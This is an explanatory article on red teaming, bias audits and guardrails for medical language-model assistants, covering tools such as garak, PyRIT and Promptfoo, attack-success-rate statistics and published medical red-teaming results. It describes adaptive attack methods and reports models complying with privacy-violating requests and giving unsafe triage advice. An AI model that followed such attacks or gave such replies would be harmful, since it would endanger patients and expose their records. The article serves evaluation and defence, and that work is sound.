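# Automated Red Teaming, Bias Audits and Medical Guardrails in Enterprise Language Model Deployment

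## What are red teaming, bias audits and medical guardrails?

Red teaming, bias audits and guardrails are three safeguards for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so that its operators find the faults before users do. A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently without justification. A guardrail is a rule, classifier or check outside the main model that blocks, changes or escalates inputs or outputs while the system runs. Hospitals, insurers, drug companies and their suppliers buy or build all three when they deploy a language model.

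Red teaming searches for failures, and a bias audit estimates a difference between groups. Both produce findings that someone then has to act on, whereas a guardrail acts automatically on real users' messages.

### An assistant in the patient portal

A patient portal is the website or app where a hospital's patients read their test results and write to their care team. A hospital might add an assistant to its portal to answer questions about medicines, symptoms and appointments. Several US health systems have done roughly this. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut began offering its patients PatientGPT, a chatbot from the company K Health, in April 2026, while two other systems were piloting Emmie, from the medical-records company Epic. The Hartford assistant explains laboratory results, flags possible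 drug interactions, helps with booking and writes summaries that patients can send to a clinician, according to the American Hospital Association's note *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the Atlantic Health system in New Jersey had its own PatientGPT by August.

People type very different messages into the same chat box. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of safety checks for cancer patients' questions, gives three examples: a question about where to park, a question about what to do for a fever of 39 °C after chemotherapy, and a statement from someone who no longer wants to live.

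Suppose a patient asks the assistant whether a new painkiller is safe to take with the blood-pressure tablets already on their record. Six parts of the system affect what happens next.

The base model, which writes the answer, is a general-purpose language model, often from an outside developer, with its own safety training. That training makes the model less harmful in general, but *CG-Probes* argues that it does not equip the model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the hospital or its vendor places before every conversation. The instructions might restrict the model to health matters and forbid it from altering prescriptions.

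Next, software searches the hospital's leaflets, a drug reference and the patient's own record, and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. The model then answers from those passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Once the input includes the patient's name and medication, it contains protected health information, which the US privacy law HIPAA defines as health data linked to an identifiable person.

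Tools let the model act as well as write. It can look up free appointments, book one or send a note to a nurse. In October 2026, Epic introduced a feature that lets Emmie and its other assistants fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). A mistake in the portal can then spread to those applications.

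The user interface is what the patient sees, including any emergency banner or button for reaching a person. The logs are the stored conversations, which also contain protected health information. Palmer reports that clinicians at Hartford were to read about 20 randomly chosen conversations each day after launch, and that a separate AI agent was to review every conversation.

### Where each safeguard attaches

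A red team can attack the base model alone or the whole assembled assistant. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make this distinction in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and argue that system-level testing should begin before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Microsoft's testers, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), likewise describe their work as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems. The distinction matters for the portal because the base model cannot reveal another patient's record or cancel the wrong appointment until the hospital connects it to patient records and a calendar.

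A red team testing the portal assistant would try, for example, to extract one patient's data by posing as a relative, or to get the assistant to endorse an unsafe dose. It would also pose as well-meaning patients who describe a serious symptom badly. Clinicians can do this by hand. In *The PIEE Cycle*, Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for clinicians to follow. It has not yet been validated, and they acknowledge that it may take considerable time and expertise. Automated red teaming uses software, often another language model, to write the test prompts and score the answers. A language model that scores another model's answers is called a judge model.

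Red teaming usually produces an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which probing caused a failure within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts must be stated because more attempts can produce more failures. In one test in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), the attacking software could continue for up to five rounds of conversation, and a model that withstands one round may well fail by the fifth. The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Palmer reports that Hartford's first red-teaming analysis found failures in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, but doesn't specify what those scenarios were. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies clinical reasoning, told Palmer that such a rate is not abnormal and that a very low one would suggest the testers had not pushed hard enough.

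Unlike red teaming, a static benchmark uses the same fixed set of test questions for every model and every run. This makes models easy to compare, but benchmarks become less useful over time because developers train towards questions they have seen, so scores climb faster than ability. Pan and colleagues and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on the safety of mental-health chatbots, both make this point using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Pan and colleagues add that patients revise their stories and leave things out, which fixed exam questions don't reproduce.

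For a bias audit, the hospital would run a counterfactual test, sending the assistant the same symptom message twice with only a personal attribute changed, such as race or income. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the recommendation changes. If 10 of 200 pairs flip from "see a doctor this week" to "rest at home", the flip rate is 5%. Some of those flips may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor therefore also needs to know how often the recommendation changes when an identical message is repeated.

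Guardrails run while the system is in use, checking what goes into the model, what comes out, or both. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) includes a small portal demonstration similar to the example here. A checking program scores the model's draft reply for medication risk, urgency and quality of evidence, then blocks it, escalates it or lets it through. The 15 invented cases include draft replies that tell a patient to change a dose with no clinician involved, which the program should block. PatientGPT uses a blunter guardrail. When patients describe their own symptoms, which happened about a third of the time in Hartford's early testing, the chatbot starts to draw on fixed clinical flowcharts. If the outcome is urgent or emergency care, it refuses further questions.

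A grounding check tests whether the documents given to the model support its answer. *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (Gangavarapu, 2024) describes a design with such a check. Software extracts the drug names and medical terms from a draft, looks them up in a medical knowledge base, and sends the draft back for correction if any do not exist.

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks. Suppose the portal receives 100 dangerous messages and 10,000 ordinary ones in a month, and its filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 90 of the dangerous messages and blocks 200 ordinary ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Refusing or filtering legitimate requests is called over-blocking,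 and in a hospital it can harm patients when the blocked message was a fair question about a drug.

The assistant can hurt a patient by recommending something harmful, such as a painkiller that interacts with the patient's tablets, which is called an error of commission. It can also make an error of omission by leaving out something the patient needs, such as the advice to go to hospital if a headache comes with a stiff neck.

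Some software can be used in more than one safeguard. For example, a judge model that scored test answers can later screen live replies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such judges, points out that the judge is then part of the patient's care, not just a measuring tool. The review suggests a trial period in which the judge scores real cases but clinicians don't see its output.

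### One product, three separate problems

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that, among other things, advises people how soon to see a clinician. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 short patient stories, and physicians assigned each a correct level of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The researchers ran each story in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends minimized the symptoms.

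This test used a fixed set of cases rather than an adaptive attack, but like red teaming, it located a specific weakness. Of 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33. In a supplementary run on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the system made no such error in 128 responses.

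The 52% needs careful interpretation because it rests on four stories and the test made the system choose one of four letters. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of the same stories on six other models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), but not on ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, 17% of answers were scored as too slow. The share was 50% when the models gave free-text answers to patient-style versions of the stories, and all of those misses were advice to be seen the same day. The 52% result therefore supports a narrower finding than the headline. When limited to four letters, ChatGPT Health repeatedly chose the slower option for an asthma attack that physicians had classed as an emergency.

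The study did not establish whether the system treated Black and white patients differently. It recommended care that was too slow for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with a gap of anywhere from 8 points in one direction to 14 in the other. In one version of a diabetic emergency, the error appeared in 4 of 8 responses for Black patients and 1 of 8 for white patients. That gap is large, but eight responses per group are too few to show whether it is real. Ramaswamy and colleagues designed the study mainly to test other things, and a bias audit would need many more pairs.

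ChatGPT Health also had a guardrail, a banner linking to a crisis line for people who mention suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only 4 of 14 stories that called for it. For one patient, who had a suicide method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described symptoms alone and in none of 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results.

If OpenAI had repaired the banner overnight, the asthma patients would still have received the same advice, because the banner covers only suicidal thoughts. If a large audit had then found identical error rates for Black and white patients, the product could still have been sending most patients with asthma attacks in both groups to the wrong place. The stress test was useful, but it did not help anyone using the product that evening.

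### Two meanings of "biomedical guardrail"

Some people use "biomedical guardrail" for a check that protects patients from bad medical answers. Others use it for a check that stops people from misusing a model's knowledge of biology or chemistry, for instance to make a pathogen or a poison. The two kinds of check share few methods. Patients are harmed by wrong answers to honest questions, whereas weapons misuse involves correct answers given to people who should not have them. A grounding check would allow those correct answers because the documents support them, so preventing misuse requires judging the request and its likely purpose.

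*Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of custom medical chatbots on the web, makes a related distinction between hallucination, meaning invented content, and deliberate abuse. Gangavarapu argues that general-purpose filters such as Llama Guard, which screen for toxic and harmful content, do not fully meet patients' need for true medical answers.

The hospital's daily concern with the portal assistant is protecting patients, and it may also inherit misuse filters with the base model. A drug company's toxicologists and virologists are the most likely to be wrongly blocked by such filters, because their legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones.

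### Where the practices came from

Red teaming takes its name from war games. Majumdar and colleagues recount that in 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, and that during the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. According to *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), the US standards institute NIST still defines a red team as a group authorized to emulate an adversary's attack. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues regret that red teaming,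 which began as a method for questioning a whole plan, has mostly become a search for flaws in finished models when applied to AI.

Bias auditing comes from the study of hiring. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with matched fictitious applications, some under distinctively white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones, and compared how many callbacks each group received. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces current tests of language models that screen résumés back to this experiment. New York City later gave "bias audit" a legal meaning. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has been audited in the preceding year, and that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios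 by race or ethnicity and sex. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold in the older four-fifths rule of US employment practice. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents counterfactual tests of single decisions as compatible with both New York's impact ratios and the four-fifths rule. Hospitals cannot use these ratios unchanged, because every job applicant wants to be selected, but a trip to the emergency department is good only for patients who need one.

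## How does an automated red-teaming run work?

An automated red-teaming run is a cycle of testing, repair and retesting. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its patient-portal assistant ever approves an unsafe combination of medicines.

The team first defines the harm and the users. "Unsafe medication advice" is too vague to score, so the team might define the harm as any reply that tells a patient to combine two drugs that, according to the hospital's drug reference, should not be taken together. It also lists the kinds of users who might trigger such a reply, since a tired parent and a patient seeking more opioids will write different messages.

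Clinicians then write seed cases, which are short starting messages with a note of what an acceptable reply must contain. Software turns each seed into variants by rewording it, translating it, surrounding it with irrelevant detail or spreading it over several messages. It sends each variant to the target, ideally the whole assistant with its documents, tools and guardrails, and stores the reply. A judge model or a simpler rule marks the reply as a pass or a failure. If the reply passes, the software may try a different approach until it finds a failure or uses up its budget of attempts, rounds of conversation or money.

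People need to check the test cases as well as the failures, because software that rewrites a medical question can make it invalid. Pan and colleagues had two physicians review samples of their altered exam questions. The physicians accepted 96% of the questions that software had turned into their opposite, but only 86% of those to which it had added options meant to be wrong. If an added option is actually right, a model that picks it is wrongly marked as failing.

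The report should list the failures along with the model version, system prompt, budget and judge, so that others can repeat the run. The team might fix a failure by adding an instruction or a guardrail, or by removing a feature. It then retests the assistant on the cases that failed and on new ones, because a fix may work only for the old wording. It should also rerun some ordinary medication questions, in case the assistant now refuses them.

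### Fixed probes and adaptive attackers

Some test messages come from a fixed probe library, a collection of prompts that people wrote in advance. A run with a fixed library takes few resources and is repeatable, so the team can send exactly the same messages before and after a fix. But the library mostly contains known attacks. According to *Writing a Probe*, the maintainers of garak, an open scanner from NVIDIA, want an article or an experiment showing that a new probe works before they accept it. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence about unpublished attacks and even weaker evidence about faults specific to one hospital's portal.

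An adaptive attacker is usually a language model that has a goal and can read the conversation so far. It writes its next message based on the target's last answer. If the portal assistant refuses to discuss a dose but offers general facts about the drug, the attacker can build on those facts, whereas a test that uses a fixed list would send the next item regardless of the answer.

Adaptive attackers need rules to keep them on task. In the exam-question test by Pan and colleagues, the attacking model could use only six kinds of alteration. It avoided combinations that had already failed, saved the heaviest combinations for the fourth and fifth rounds, and stopped when the tested model first answered incorrectly. It applied every alteration to the original question, not to the previous variant, which kept the medical content from drifting. Even with such rules, two adaptive runs may use different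 sequences of attacks, so a team comparing versions of its assistant still needs some fixed cases.

### What garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo automate

Three widely known open tools cover most of the cycle, though they divide the work differently.

garak is a scanner. A user points it at a model or an application and it runs all its active probes unless told otherwise. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the documentation for version 0.18.0, counts more than 190 probes, some static and others dynamic or adaptive. A "generator" connects garak to the target, "buffs" alter prompts by encoding, paraphrasing or translating them, and "detectors" check the replies. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. It writes a report of every attempt and a separate log of those that exposed a weakness. The examples of probes that NVIDIA gives concern jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model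 out of its safety rules), leaked data, toxic content and similar general problems. A hospital would have to add its own cases about drug doses or urgent symptoms.

Microsoft's PyRIT is closer to a set of components that users combine. Its *user guide* describes datasets of seed prompts, converters that transform prompts into other text, audio, images or video, single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and scorers that give a true/false verdict or a rating. A database stores the conversations and scores. According to Microsoft's design notes, converters can be stacked and a scorer can call its own model. Users can run standard assessments from the command line, work by hand in a browser or write their own attacks in Python. People can also intervene during a run. According to *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a Talk Python interview about the tool, a person can edit the attack prompt before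 it is sent and can decide the final score. In the portal test, a pharmacist could do both.

With Promptfoo, the tester writes a configuration file that names the target, describes its purpose, and sets the number of tests. The file also lists "plugins" for the kinds of harm to test and "strategies" for the methods of attack. A judge model scores the target's replies against a written rubric. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends defining what counts as a pass or a failure in the rubric, rather than just asking the judge whether a reply is harmful. Different judge models agree more often when the rubric includes these definitions.

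Promptfoo also recommends a baseline run with no attack strategy. If a large share of cases already "fail" in this run, the cases or the rubric may be at fault, and those failures cannot be attributed to an attack. garak's developers are building something similar, which garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* (2026) describes as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026.

Companies can chain these parts together. The software company Red Hat, for example, has a workflow that starts with a single call and links generated test data, a garak-based harness and guardrails. People still have to decide which medication errors matter and what a safe reply looks like.

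### A procedure for clinicians

In the PIEE cycle, clinicians make those decisions, write the prompts and judge the replies. PIEE stands for planning and preparation, information gathering and prompt generation, execution, and evaluation. Trabilsy and colleagues illustrate it with a 40-year-old woman due to have cosmetic surgery on her nose. She no longer takes her diabetes medicines regularly, and a blood test shows that her blood sugar is poorly controlled.

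In the planning phase, the testers asked whether a model would recommend postponing the operation, and they suspected it might defer to rank. They wrote a prompt in which a senior surgeon described the case and considered the patient fit for surgery. The model replied that the decision was the surgeon's, but that it would be better to get the blood sugar under control first. The testers gave this reply low marks because it did not firmly oppose an unsafe plan, although it contained little or no false information. A simple rule that looked for a mention of blood sugar would have passed the reply.

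In another prompt, a tester posed as a junior doctor, and the model plainly recommended postponing. That prompt also proposed giving the patient an unrelated drug, so the comparison does not prove that the model defers to rank.

For evaluation, PIEE combines true and false positive rates with labels for truthfulness, a test for social bias and a card of seven ethical questions that a reviewer scores from 1 to 5. The card needs revision before a hospital uses it. A 5 is supposed to mean the most dangerous reply, yet in the worked example the poor reply gets "low ratings". Some questions are about good behavior and others about bad, so two reviewers could easily score the same reply in opposite directions.

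Trabilsy and colleagues were testing the procedure in three clinical areas at the Mayo Clinic, with blinded reviewers, and expected preliminary findings in late 2025. Because the procedure takes so much of clinicians' time, it probably makes sense for now to have them write the seeds and check samples of the scores, and to have software do the rest.

### Why a success rate needs its budget

If each try has a 2% chance of producing a failure, then 50 independent tries will produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Two teams could therefore test the same assistant with the same attack and correctly report 2% and 64%, if one reports the failure rate per try and the other reports the chance of at least one failure in 50 tries.

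Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. Promptfoo recounts one of their examples, in which an earlier paper tested its own attack with 392 tries per target and a rival method with only one. With 392 tries, an attack that works on 1% of tries succeeds against about 98% of targets. Chouldechova and colleagues also got a success rate of 83% without a jailbreak, by drawing 50 replies to each plain request from Llama 2 7B Chat, an old and small model, and keeping the most harmful one.

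The formula assumes that every try has the same independent chance of producing a failure, which is often untrue. Suppose 2% of the test cases fail every time and the rest never do. The average is still 2% per try, but repeating each case 50 times will find failures in only 2% of the cases. A team can tell these situations apart by reporting the result for each case as well as the overall average.

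The right number of attempts depends on whom the run simulates. A thief after medical records might try hundreds of times, while an honest patient asks once or twice. But a hospital has many honest patients, and if 50 of them each ask a question that the assistant gets wrong 2% of the time, there is again a 64% chance that at least one gets a bad answer. For the portal, the team should therefore report both the failure rate on the first try and the rate within a stated number of tries. When a run stops at the first success, Promptfoo suggests also reporting the median number of attempts and the cost per success.

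The choice of cases affects the rate too. According to Promptfoo, Chouldechova and colleagues took ten political prompts that a published benchmark labels as forbidden and checked them against OpenAI's usage policy. One clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A medical test set could have the same flaw if a correct answer about a painkiller's maximum dose counted as a successful attack.

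For similar reasons, garak's developers warn in their FAQ that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared. The tool can instead report a Z-score, which shows how far a target's pass rate on one probe is from the average for a reference group of models. However, a system can score above that average and still be unsafe for patients.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the hospital runs 690 independent cases and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of 690 passes in a row would be (1 − p)^690, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.43%. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. At that rate, a system would fail about 4,300 times in a million similar messages.

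The upper bound depends on the cases being independent. Software might have produced the 690 cases by making 23 variants of each of 30 seed questions. If the variants of a question tend to pass or fail together, the test is equivalent to little more than 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is closer to 10%. Adding more rewordings of the same 30 questions would barely lower it.

The 4,300 failures apply to a million messages generated in the same way as the test cases, not to the portal's next million messages. The team picks adversarial cases that look likely to cause trouble, and an adaptive attacker then searches for the worst version of each, so the failure rate may be far higher than the rate among ordinary patients. It can also be too low, because patients will write things that nobody on the team imagined.

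To estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, the hospital needs a random sample of real conversations. Hartford HealthCare's plan for clinicians to read about 20 a day would yield about 600 in a month. If none of those contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that month's conversations would be 0.5%. But a sample this size can easily miss rare dangers. If one conversation in a thousand involves an emergency, a month's sample will probably contain none. Red teaming can produce hundreds of simulated emergencies in an afternoon, so the hospital needs both methods.

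### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that the judge scores the replies correctly. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested that assumption with garak 0.13.2, an older version. They collected about 23,000 replies from Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini and scored each one twice, first with garak's default detectors and then with Grok-4.1 as the judge. Most of the default detectors follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain words. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the replies, and in six they disagreed on more than half.

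Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In the 22 disputed categories, the default detectors matched it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89%, although the defaults did better in four categories. These figures are approximate because the reference is also a model and was checked against only one human annotator, the paper's first author, with whom it agreed on 93% of 200 replies. The disagreement between the default detectors and Grok-4.1 doesn't depend on the reference. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* lists precision and recall for individual garak detectors, though the developers have not yet evaluated all of them.

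When a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the failure rate. Sensitivity is another name for the judge's true positive rate, and specificity is the share of sound replies that it correctly passes. The observed failure rate is a mixture of real failures that the judge catches and sound replies that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

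*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Pan and colleagues used this correction in their test for false medical statements. Their detector had a sensitivity of 0.83, and its other published scores imply a specificity of about 0.79. It flagged about 66% of replies on average, so the corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.79 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.79 − 1), or about 73%. Pan and colleagues report 74%. If 730 of 1,000 replies are false, the detector catches about 606 of them and wrongly flags about 57 of the other 270, for a total of 663, or about 66%.

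If a hospital's assistant gave false replies only 1% of the time, the same detector would still flag about 22% of its replies, nearly all of them wrongly. A raw score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how common failures are.

The correction works only if the judge errs as often in the new test as it did when the team measured its accuracy. Pan and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy on prompts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed on, together with near-ideal answers that physicians had vetted. Newer models may make subtler mistakes, which the judge could miss more often.

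A weak judge also makes the corrected figure less certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator. Halving the denominator, which is 0.62 in the example above, would roughly double the margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and code to calculate it.

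The formula is no help when the judge flags nothing, because it then gives a true rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The hospital's 690 clean cases could also include missed defects, so clinicians should read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed as well as those it failed.

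### Juries of judge models

Another way to deal with unreliable judges is to use several. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had the model Ministral-14B answer 3,000 questions from three medical question sets. They discarded 151 empty answers and gave the rest to a jury of five models: Ministral-14B itself, Gemma 3-27B, Nemotron-30B, OLMo-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each juror scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of patient choice and breach of privacy. The software took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and flagged the answer if any median reached 0.4.

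The jury flagged 13.4% of answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 9.0% of answers to questions from Indian entrance exams and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. False information was the most common reason in all three sets.

The jurors scored the same categories of harm very differently. Gemma scored social harms, such as stereotyping, at about twice the jury's average, while Qwen scored false information at only 0.4 times the average. A hospital that had used Qwen alone would have missed much of what the other four flagged. The median of five scores stays within the range of the other three even when two jurors are far off.

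However, the median also discards a lone juror's score even when it is correct. Nemotron's privacy scores were more than twice the average, yet privacy harm contributed to only one of the 235 flagged answers. Nemotron may have been oversensitive, or the other jurors may have missed real problems. No physician labeled the answers, so we can't tell which.

For the same reason, the jury's flag rate of 13.4% does not measure how many answers would endanger a patient. The jurors' instructions described scores of up to 0.5 as acceptable, but a median of 0.4 was enough to flag an answer. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa concede that one of their worked examples may be a false alarm. Ministral may also have scored its own answers generously, since it was the most lenient juror overall.

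Adding judges does not always improve accuracy. When Erez and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 by majority vote, the vote matched their reference 88.1% of the time, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone at 89.3%. The two weaker judges could outvote the best one. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa propose giving more weight to the more reliable judges, but a team can do that only after people have labeled enough replies to show which judges are reliable.

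## What has red teaming found in medical language models?

Published red-teaming results for medical language models range from failure on almost every question to nearly perfect scores. Much of that range comes from how researchers choose their cases and count failures, so readers need to know what each test contained to interpret its score.

Early red teaming of medical language models relied on people. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes an event at which Chang, Farah and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. The participants wrote 376 different prompts to test versions of ChatGPT on clinical cases, and sorted the inappropriate answers into problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Six reviewers with medical training then rechecked the exchanges. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's answers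 and about a sixth of GPT-4's were inappropriate, and giving GPT-4 access to the internet did not reduce that share.

In August 2024, clinicians and computer scientists held a similar exercise at a workshop before the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference. They looked for realistic clinical prompts whose answers could harm a patient, then tried each one on all the available models. The organizers argued that clinicians can find faults that developers without clinical training may not recognize. But a hospital can't convene a group of specialists every time a vendor updates its model.

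### Fifteen models under adaptive attack

Pan and colleagues automated most of this work. Their method, DAS ("dynamic, automatic and systematic"), tests a model for robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. A full audit of one commercial model costs about $35 to $40 in usage fees and takes at most half a day.

The study appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026, according to *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where several of the researchers work. The newest model version the study tested dates from June 2025, about a year earlier. The models were GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Gemma 3 and MedGemma from Google; DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B from Alibaba; Llama 4 Scout from Meta; and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model.

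The main robustness test used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each model, the researchers took 100 questions it had answered correctly. The o3-based adaptive attacker described in the previous section then had up to five rounds per question to make the model fail. With o3-mini added as a sixteenth model, the median failure rate was 94%. o4-mini was the most robust, failing on 69 of its 100 questions, followed by o3 with 77 and DeepSeek-R1 with 80. HuatuoGPT-o1, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout failed on all 100.

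Pan and colleagues rated how plausible each of the attacker's six alterations is in real use:

| Alteration | What changes | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right answer | Low |
| Question inversion | The model must pick every option that is *not* the best answer | Low |
| Choice expansion | Extra wrong options bring the total to eight or nine | Low |
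| Narrative distraction | The question includes an irrelevant remark, such as a relative's unrelated diagnosis | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Short remarks favor a wrong answer, for instance by citing colleagues' opinions | High |
| Physiological impossibility | One measurement or dose becomes impossible, and the model must notice | High |

Question inversion, one of the least plausible of the six alterations, was the most effective, causing failure 60% of the time on average when used alone. Narrative distraction, in which the patient mentions something irrelevant, was the least effective at 19%, although MCML writes that models "frequently collapsed" under either one.

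### What the 94% counts

One of the study's worked examples shows that a small error can count as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked why a man's gonorrhea had left him with no lasting immunity, and it answered correctly through four rounds of alterations to the question. In the fifth, the attacker added a remark about a puppy's vaccinations and asked which of five explanations were *not* the best one. Four options were now correct, and the model picked three of them. The one it left out was about vaccination, so the distraction may well have worked. The test gives no partial credit, so this answer counted as much as one that recommended a dangerous drug.

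The impossible measurements raise a similar problem. A model that overlooked an absurd laboratory value but still chose the right diagnosis failed, because the only correct answer was now that the text contained false information. A hospital would want its assistant to notice the error, but the patient would still have received the right diagnosis.

Starting with questions the model answered correctly also affects the result. Pan and colleagues had good reason to do this, since it separates fragile reasoning from ignorance, but it means a model's score can only fall. Some of the original correct answers will also have been lucky guesses. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from five options will score about 60%, and about one in six of its correct answers will be luck.

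The attacker then gets several chances. If each round had an independent 43% chance of success, the model would fail 94% of the questions within five rounds. The real rounds are not independent, since the attacker changes its approach after each failure. Still, 43% is well within the 19% to 60% range for single alterations, so the 94% is compatible with a model that gets most altered questions right on the first try.

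A change to the instructions may also explain part of the almost total failure of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3. Before any attack, the researchers replaced the statement that only one option could be correct with one saying that more than one could be. This lowered the median score on the full exam from 86% to 80%, but it lowered those three models' scores by more than 35%. The researchers kept the new instruction for all the attacks.

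The results were consistent when Pan and colleagues repeated the whole test three times on o3, Qwen3 and MedGemma, with failure rates varying by only a few percentage points. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 often failed at the first alteration, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lasted more than three rounds on average. The test shows that a high exam score can depend on the exact form of the questions, but not that these models would give wrong answers to 94% of patients.

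A second robustness test more closely resembles a patient portal. It used 192 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set that lists criteria a good reply to each conversation should meet, such as including an essential warning. The attacker picked a criterion that the model's first reply had met, then rewrote the user's message once, using only distraction, bait or an impossible value. The model failed if its new reply no longer met that criterion. The six best models each failed more than 70% of the time, and the differences between their failure rates were small enough to be due to chance.

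This result is stronger evidence about patient conversations than the 94%, because it came from a single attempt and excluded the three least plausible alterations. Two physicians judged at least 92% of the rewritten messages of each kind to be valid, and the judge model, GPT-4.1, matched physicians' judgments on 189 of 197 replies. But the attacker could choose which of several criteria to target, so a failed reply might have met all the others. Even a harmless rewording will sometimes make a model omit a point it made before, and that would also count as a failure.

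### Privacy failures without an attack

The privacy test consisted of 81 requests that a model could not fulfill without breaking HIPAA or the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They covered everyday lapses such as misdirected emails, oversharing with colleagues and posts on social media. On average, the models failed on 86% of these requests even without an attack.

The requests also included an instruction to return only a text ready for copying, with no commentary. Because this discourages the model from adding a warning, Pan and colleagues also tested the requests without it, and the average fell only to 84%.

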